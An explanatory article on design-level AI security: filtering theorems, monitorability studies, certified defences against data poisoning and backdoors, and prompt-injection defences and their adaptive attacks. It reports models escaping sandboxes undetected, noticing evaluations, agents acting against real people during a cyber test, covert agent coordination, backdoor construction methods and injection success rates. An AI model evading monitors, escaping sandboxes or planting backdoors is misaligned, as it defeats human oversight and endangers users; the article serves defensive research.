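# Securing AI systems by design: provably secure training, architectural restrictions and verifiable certificates

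## Guarantees that do not depend on watching an AI system

Securing an AI system by design means building it so that certain harmful actions cannot happen, whether or not anyone notices an attempt. A limit that holds because of how the system is built is a design-level guarantee. The more common approach is monitoring, in which people or programs observe a system's outputs, actions or internal activity and try to recognise bad behaviour.

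Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text a small piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Training runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the output moves closer to what the developer wants. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can yet read them as a programmer reads code, so developers learn what a model does largely by trying it out.

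A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it call tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. Some of those emails may come from strangers, and a stranger can plant instructions in an email, hoping the agent will follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

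### Recognising an attack and ruling it out

One way to stop an email assistant from leaking private files is to monitor it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one model reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The review can happen before or after an action takes effect. Either way, the protection depends on the monitor recognising that the action leaks private files.

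The other option is a small guard program that blocks any message to an address outside the user's contacts, whether the cause is a prompt injection, a bug or a malicious model. Such a rule acts while the agent is running, as a monitor does, but it counts as design because it does not need to recognise an attack. However, it also blocks harmless messages to new customers. If the developer softens the rule to "block messages that look like leaks", the guarantee no longer holds, because something has to judge what a leak looks like.

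Ordinary safety training does not provide a guarantee either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something works only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. They compare it to an access check that gives the right answer 99% of the time. That might be good enough against accidents, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better, because they search for inputs that work and then reuse them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by international experts, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A defence that stopped 93% of independent attempts would have the same failure rate over ten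 attempts.

### What the filtering theorems prove

Better monitors improve those odds, but one common type, the external filter, cannot be guaranteed to catch everything harmful for every possible model. External filters screen a model's prompts or answers without access to its weights. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can catch all harmful prompts, and that in some settings none can catch all harmful outputs.

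The theorem on prompts shows that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The speed condition matches practice, since companies keep filters small to limit delay and cost. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that this difference in computing power makes the filters vulnerable.

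The theorem on outputs holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to judge from the text, since a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

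Both theorems are worst-case results, showing that some models defeat such filters but not whether any particular commercial model does. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They defend the result by citing a 2016 attack in which someone stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

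Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments, testing two public filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety measures). Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through and Google's ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were disguised with simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%. The experiments show that two small filters are weak, which is a much more modest claim than the theorem. The proofs also do not rule out monitors that can see inside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to the weights.

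Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) showed in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* that reading a transcript is not enough to rule out hidden coordination between two agents.

### How well monitors work in practice

AISI's tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder, which makes the theorems more worrying. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated.

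When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, monitors can read that reasoning. AISI therefore measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working, using the time a strong competition student would need as the measure of difficulty. According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model in earlier tests.

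AISI also placed agents in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, and had a monitor check their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its total, and comes from a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. In a separate test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

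OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, as proxies for monitorability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. This matters to OpenAI because monitorability is a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

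Even so, monitors catch a lot of misbehaviour. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) writes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

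A monitor's score also depends heavily on the attacker. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study of a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of harmful actions under standard attacks, and up to 23% once the researchers had optimised the attacks. The lower range is probably the better guide for a carelessly misbehaving agent, but anyone who expects a determined adversary needs to plan for a miss rate of up to 23%.

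Design has limits as well. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. He also notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, which is encouraging for proofs about small, well-defined components. A restriction can also have holes that its builders never discover if they are not looking. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

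AISI combined design-level restrictions with monitoring after an accident in one of its 2026 cyber evaluations, in which agents with internet access took action against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. Design-level methods seem most valuable as a supplement to monitoring, especially where a single miss would cause serious harm.

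Specialists give these guarantees some priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what AI security most needs. The respondents ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, hardware that protects a model while it runs fourth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that several of its authors have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell related services.

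### Where a developer can build a guarantee

There are three places to put a guarantee: the training of the model, the architecture of the system, and certificates that outsiders can check.

Guarantees can begin at the training stage. An attacker who adds or alters training examples can change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. Some backdoors can evade every efficient test of the finished model, so some training methods instead limit how much a small number of examples can influence the model.

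Architecture covers what the model and its surrounding software can do. The guard program on the email assistant is one example. Because such a program is ordinary code, engineers can sometimes prove that it works correctly without trusting the model.

A certificate is evidence for a claim about an AI system that a customer or auditor can check without trusting the developer. It does not restrain the system by itself. A certificate might be a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer, or a proof that a particular model produced a particular output. It can also be an attestation, which is a statement signed by hardware about which code is running on it.

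### What a guarantee covers and what it assumes

Every guarantee has conditions, and a reader can find most of them by asking what the proof covers, which adversaries it holds against, and what someone relying on the guarantee still has to trust.

A specification is a precise statement of the property to prove. For the email assistant, it could be "no email leaves for an address outside the contact list". The proof covers only that property. If the thief is already one of the user's contacts, or if the assistant can upload files to a website, private data can still leak while the specification holds.

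A threat model states who the adversary is, what they control and what they want. Here the adversary might be a stranger who can send the user any message, cannot modify the assistant's software and wants a copy of the user's tax records. The guarantee may well fail against a colleague who can edit the contact list, since the threat model does not include that person.

The trusted computing base is every part, including people, that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the email rule, these parts are the guard program, the contact list and whoever maintains it, the operating system and the chip. The assistant's model is not among them, so no failure of the model can break the rule. But a language model used as a monitor is part of the trusted computing base, and so are the logs it reads. Rein therefore urges operators to treat the tools that record and display an agent's activity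 as security-critical.

Certificates draw on three further ideas from cryptography. The first is the commitment, a short value that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it, so that nobody can swap it later without being detected. A company could run its weights and a random number through a standard hash function, which condenses any file to a short string, and publish the resulting 64 characters. If the company later shows an auditor different weights, the string the auditor computes will not match the published one.

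Soundness means that a checker is very unlikely to accept a false claim. In a classroom example, Anna wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)^20, about one in a million.

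A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Ben ends the game convinced that the balls are different colours, but he doesn't know which one is red. An AI company could use such a proof to show a customer that the model it committed to produced a given answer, while keeping the weights secret. The proof would not show whether the answer was correct.

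## Training methods that limit poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from the public web, where anyone can add or edit pages. Nobody can read all of it, so some poisoned examples may get through. Several training methods therefore limit how much a small number of examples can change the finished model, without anyone having to identify the bad ones. These methods assume that the developer is honest and only the data is suspect. A customer who distrusts the developer needs other defences, which work on the finished model.

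### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The simplest method is deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. A hash function divides the training examples into many separate parts, and the developer trains one model on each part. All the models answer each question, and the system returns the most common answer.

The hash assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore only one model. If the developer instead cut the list into equal pieces, deleting an example near the top would shift every later example and could change all the parts.

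Suppose 50 models sort a customer's email, and 36 vote for "complaint", 10 for "invoice" and 4 for "order". The attacker's best move is to turn a "complaint" vote into an "invoice" vote, which narrows the gap of 26 by two. After 13 such changes, the two labels are tied at 23 votes each. If ties go to the original winner, 13 inserted or deleted examples cannot alter the result, though a fourteenth could. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses a slightly stricter rule that does not rely on winning ties. It requires a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes to certify a result against k changes, so it certifies this result against 12.

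The certified radius is 13, meaning that the result provably stays the same after up to 13 additions or removals of training examples. Replacing an example counts as two changes, since it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the data, the models and the training settings, and it assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to start with, but does have to trust the code that splits the data, trains the models and counts the votes.

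The certificate does not show that "complaint" is the right answer, and it covers only one exact input. If the email contains a trigger phrase, the certificate means that models trained without the poison would have given that email the same answer. It does not show whether removing the phrase would change the answer.

Voting takes a lot of computing, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble of 3,000 models for recognising handwritten digits that took 3,000 times the memory of ordinary training and about 20 hours of computing. Digit recognition is a small task, and the same increase is much harder to manage for a language model.

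### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy is a way of training a single model so that no one record affects it much. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it also limits what a poisoner can do. The usual method caps each example's influence on every weight update, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

A number called ε measures the protection. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε is a stronger guarantee. Practical methods also allow a small extra probability of failure, written δ.

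The bound for several records follows from changing them one at a time. Suppose ε is 2, and a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of learning to reveal a certain password. One poisoned record can multiply that chance by at most e^2, or about 7.4. Each further record can multiply it by up to the same factor again, so k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With five poisoned records, the bound on the chance is about 2%. With seven, it exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

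An ε of 2 is realistic for a language model. Google's VaultGemma, which has one billion weights, was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. It guarantees an ε of at most 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion. The guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as one record. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows with the number of changed records, and at 13 changed sequences it alone pushes the bound above 100%.

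### What 250 documents can do

These limits look small compared with the number of documents an attacker needs in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes. Earlier work had assumed an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

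The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

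The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers train a finished language model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

A voting ensemble would need a lead of 500 votes to guarantee a result against 250 inserted documents. Even if the models always agreed, the developer would have to train 500 of them and run them all for every answer. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens for each model, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in the study.

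Differential privacy does no better, because at an ε of 2, changing 250 records can multiply a probability by up to e^500, a number with 218 digits. The average poisoned document was longer than one of VaultGemma's sequences, so 250 documents would count as more than 250 records. Lowering the factor for 250 records to e^2 would require an ε of 0.008, and the extra noise would make it much harder for the model to learn anything.

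However, both bounds assume that every poisoned document does as much damage as possible, and real ones seem to do far less. If an attacker spread 250 documents over 50 parts, each model would train on about five, which is probably too few to install this backdoor. An attacker who knows the hash function could write documents that all land in chosen parts, but would still have to poison enough models to change the result of the vote, which is 14 in the email example. If poisoning each one took more than 100 documents, the attacker would need over 1,400, although models trained on less data might be easier to poison.

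Ghitu and Wicker found experimental support for this more hopeful view. They altered 10% of a dataset of human preferences between answers, far more than any certificate could cover, and compared a single model with a vote among 20 models. In the case where the single model was most vulnerable, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. These results give developers good reason to use voting, but they cover only one type of attack, and a better attack might do more damage.

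Ordinary training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They could not say which ways of mixing made the backdoor last longer, so a developer cannot count on any fixed amount of clean training to remove one.

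### Guarantees for a single model

Abstract gradient training avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by tracking how poisoned data could change a single model. For each weight, the training program keeps the lowest and highest values that any permitted poisoning could have produced.

Suppose the attacker can replace one example in every batch of 100, and the program limits each example's push on a weight to between −1 and 1. Replacing an example can then change the average push by at most 2/100. If the program moves each weight by a tenth of the average push, the attacker can make the weight at most 0.002 higher or lower after the first step. These ranges widen as training goes on, partly because uncertainty about the weights makes the effect of clean examples uncertain. After training, the program works out which answers are possible for any weights within the ranges. If only one answer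 is possible, no poisoning within the assumed limit could have changed it.

This typically adds less computation than a second training run, according to Sosnin and colleagues, but the guarantees are weaker than those from voting. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the ensemble of 3,000 models had higher certified accuracy (the share of test answers provably correct despite the poison) in every comparison. The ranges also become looser as networks get wider or deeper.

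The method has worked on small image networks. In one test, a network with two convolutional layers was trained on retinal scans, and its last layer was then fine-tuned on a disease it had not seen before. Half of each batch of 6,000 images showed the new disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of those 3,000 images. Changing the limit on how much each example could alter the network could raise certified accuracy, but it lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat.

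Much of the weakness comes from assuming that all the weights could reach their worst values at the same time. In a toy problem with 128 training examples, a 10-parameter model and one flipped label, the simple ranges had a total width of about 340 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. An exact calculation gave a width of about 15 but took 54 minutes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact approach to cover the test results as well. It expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack and computes a limit on the damage any attack could do. When the best attack found reaches that limit, the developer knows exactly how much damage poisoning can do.

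So far, the exact method is practical only for tiny models. The experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still produced a valid but looser guarantee. The looser methods, including abstract gradient training, certified an accuracy of 0% on these small datasets, so the exact method is useful for finding where they lose precision.

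Both methods analyse one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. The attacker can alter examples but cannot reorder them. A developer who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

### Certificates for generated text and tool calls

Language models are harder to certify than classifiers because each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoned data changes the first token of an answer, the rest of the answer may be completely different, and a certificate for the tenth token of the original answer no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker handle this by having the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the winning token. The certified radius of a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it.

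There are two kinds of guarantee against poisoned data, stability and validity. Stability means that the poison cannot change any token in the answer, which is often stricter than a user needs. For example, cleaning advice can begin with "You should" or "To sanitise" without harm. Validity means that the poison cannot produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

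A certificate for validity can have a larger radius. In the email example, an attacker might want the label "order", which had only 4 votes. Each poisoned example can move one vote from "complaint" to "order". After 16 moves both labels have 20 votes, so if ties go to the original winner, the attacker needs 17 poisoned examples to make "order" win. Changing the result to "invoice" takes only 14. When several labels are popular, the attacker has to take votes from all of them, and the algorithm calculates the fewest poisoned examples needed.

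To test this on an agent, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, to choose among 150 tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate version of the model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 training examples to make the agent call a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible when 500 models vote.

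The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but a certificate can protect its wrong choices as strongly as its right ones. Running all 500 versions one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble run about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and its median radius to 163.

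Certificates for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human preferences between answers, using base models with one to four billion parameters. If the attacker could change one training example, plain voting guaranteed that, on average, about the first six tokens would stay the same. With nine, the average was half a token or less. The guarantee against a specific harmful answer covered more text, at 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and 8 or 9 with nine, which is enough to protect a short command but not a page of advice.

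These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-calling models share one base model, so a backdoor in the base could affect all 500 votes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attack that places 250 documents in the base model's training text, however large the radius. To cover that attack, the developer would have to train a separate base model from scratch for each of the 500 models.

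### When the trainer is the attacker

These methods don't help if the attacker runs the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later secretly sell applicants advice on which small details to change so that the model approves any loan.

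"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures and can be added to any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden check of whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model's answer changes. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a bank that uses the model could test it for years without setting off the backdoor. An expert who reads the weights might still notice the check.

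A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a proof that the trainer followed the agreed method would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered those numbers.

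The same paper offers a defence called evaluation-time immunisation, which does not need to detect anything. The user runs the model on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and averages the answers. Inputs that are close together get similar averages, so an attacker cannot change the answer much with a small edit.

The theorem quantifies this for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. If the noise has size σ and two inputs are a distance t apart, the model's averaged answers to them differ by at most about 3.8t/σ. With noise of size 10, an edit of size 0.5 can change the averaged answer by at most about 0.19. The bound holds for every such model, however its trainer built it.

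Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real differences between inputs. The theorem limits the extra average error to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input features and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer can change. This limit assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true answer changes smoothly. A user who doubts those assumptions can measure accuracy on test data. The protection against small edits doesn't depend on them.

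However, an attacker who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that needs larger edits than the noise can hide, and adding more noise in response may make the model useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the trainer can also defeat averaging without a large edit, by making the model wrong on every input near a chosen target. For instance, a tax authority's fraud detector could flag one person's return and everything similar to it. The average of these wrong answers is still wrong, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

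### Asking about random points instead

The method in the 2024 paper avoids the corrupted neighbourhood by querying the model at random points elsewhere and working out the correct answer from the results. The researchers compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs. The method works when the correct answers follow a known type of pattern.

For example, if a function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a user can find f(x) without running the model on x. Suppose the true function multiplies a number by 3 and takes the remainder after division by 101. For the input 20, the correct output is 60, but the trainer has planted a backdoor that makes the model output 0. The user picks a random number, say 50, and runs the model on 70 and 50 instead. The model outputs 8 and 49. Subtracting gives −41, and adding 101 gives 60, so the user gets the correct output without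 knowing about the backdoor.

The method works because r is random, which makes r and x + r each equally likely to be any of the 101 possible inputs. The attacker therefore cannot steer either question towards a corrupted input. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the process 15 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong result to less than one in five billion.

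Real data doesn't wrap around like remainders, so if an input must lie within some range, x + r may fall outside it, and the attacker's choice of x affects where x + r lands. The method therefore uses random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. It fits the pattern to the model's answers at those points, extends it to x, repeats the process and takes the median.

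Their theorems cover tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of limited degree. Here the user needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions does not depend on the number of input features. But fitting a line through distant points magnifies small errors. With 100 input features, the basic method for linear functions guarantees answers accurate to within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. For polynomials, the magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

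The theorems also cover yes-or-no tasks that are close to a Fourier-heavy function. Any yes-or-no function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and in a Fourier-heavy function every pattern that appears has a large weight. Such functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. For these tasks, the user can build a complete clean model by querying the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimating their weights from new labelled data. An attacker cannot hide an important pattern without making the suspect model noticeably inaccurate.

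In all these cases, the theorems guarantee that the cleaned answers will be essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied, as long as it was accurate enough on average. The user can check the average accuracy with random test examples, but still has to trust that the task fits the pattern and, in these theorems, that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed region. Nobody knows of such a pattern for good answers in English, so the theorems do not cover language models. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models in future.

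### Poisoning also teaches the defender

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options than a malicious trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for everyone else to work out. A trigger rule might be the presence of one phrase, or something subtler such as a writing style.

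To install a rule through poisoned labels, an attacker gives the training program examples that do and don't meet the rule, labelled with the behaviour the attacker wants. If the attack succeeds, the finished model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so training has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same program. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

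Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule was that the number at one secret position had to be at least 512. The hard rule was that the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples. Kaneko then repeated the test with three types of trigger from earlier research.

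| Trigger rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Patterns in word choice | 90% | 88% |

*Accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would give 50%. The first two rows show the range across four models, and the others show averages.*

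On the hard rule, the attackers' models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had partly memorised the examples without learning the rule. With only 16 positions, the rule is hard for the usual training methods but has not been shown to resist every algorithm. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem but doesn't test its full cryptographic strength.

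The defender's biggest problem is getting labelled examples of the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' attack, the trigger is only a short phrase, and anyone who saw a few of the poisoned documents together could probably spot it, but the defender doesn't know which 250 documents are poisoned. Kaneko's theorem applies only after the defender has found representative examples, perhaps by investigating an incident or testing the model with hostile prompts.

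An existing tool can sometimes supply these labelled examples. In another experiment, the backdoor responded only when a text contained every phrase on a secret list. Kaneko used Piccolo, a program that searches a model for likely triggers, to propose inputs, then labelled each one by whether the backdoor responded. From these examples, the defender could recover the rule for lists of up to eight phrases, though longer lists needed more examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

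The theorem also assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and that the rule enters training only through the labels. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or craft training inputs to match a secret key. It therefore does not conflict with the undetectable backdoors of 2022, which use the first two methods. Recovering a rule also does not remove the backdoor. When a defender cannot get examples of the trigger, Kaneko suggests removing the backdoor without detecting it as the natural alternative, but nobody has yet proved that this works for language models.

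## Restrictions built into the model itself

A model trained on clean data can still follow instructions that a stranger hides in an email. Developers can change the network so that it treats the user's words differently from the stranger's. They can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, or cap how fast its outputs change with its inputs. Only the cap comes with a proof about how the model behaves. The other methods are supported by measurements, some of which have turned out to be unreliable.

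### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The table has one entry per token, so "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger did. The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores the earlier tokens and draws more information from those with higher scores. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that the score has no term for where a token came from.

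Developers usually mark the source of a text with special tokens, such as one that opens the user's turn. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source more from the text's style than from these tokens.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can guarantee a fix inside such a network. Under their specification, decisions such as whether to call a tool may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its writer encoded it.

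Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the numbers inside the model. If both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the patterns of numbers they produce. TV is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

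Embeddings must overlap, because both kinds of text use the same words. For later layers, which take context into account, the proof assumes some overlap. The next step in the argument is that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same message in endlessly many ways. This rules out a guarantee from training, but it does not show that every such model can be attacked in practice. The theorem also does not cover networks that completely block attention to untrusted text where it could affect these decisions, or systems where software outside the model authorises tool calls.

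### Structured queries and rotated embeddings

Databases once had a similar problem, with attackers typing commands into fields meant for names or search terms. Developers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. A small program takes the instruction and the data as two inputs, removes anything in the data that imitates the reserved marker tokens, and joins the two with real markers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples that include stray instructions in the data and answers that ignore them.

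The program is ordinary code, so it can reliably keep reserved markers out of a stranger's email. Whether the model follows the markers depends on its training. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every type of hand-written attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss of usefulness. But an automated search that uses a model's weights to find effective text succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without the defence.

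*ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. It splits each data token's embedding into consecutive pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). If the embedding of "send" were (3, 1, 2, 5), the same word in an email would become (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new embedding is at right angles to the original and has the same length, and the rotation adds no parameters to the model. The email program controls which text is rotated, and a stranger cannot prevent the rotation by writing something in an email.

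The developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks so that it learns to use the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues did this with six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and used no examples of attacks. On average, the success rate of instructions hidden in ordinary text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the rate for instructions hidden in code fell from 15.3% to 8.8%. On a harder set of attacks, the success rate fell only from 45% to 36%, and for Llama 2 7B it rose from 45% to 50%.

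The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the hidden instructions normal embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also distinguish instructions from data perfectly using the embeddings. The information was therefore available to the model, but it still followed some of the hidden instructions because nothing in the network forces later layers to act on a token's origin.

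### What happened when attackers adapted

All the attacks on ASIDE came from fixed collections written without knowledge of the defence, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and keep revising the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with automated attackers that learned from each attempt, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

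StruQ failed in every case tested. The tests also covered Meta's version of SecAlign, a successor to StruQ that trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow the injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents encounter planted instructions while using tools, fixed attacks against SecAlign had succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

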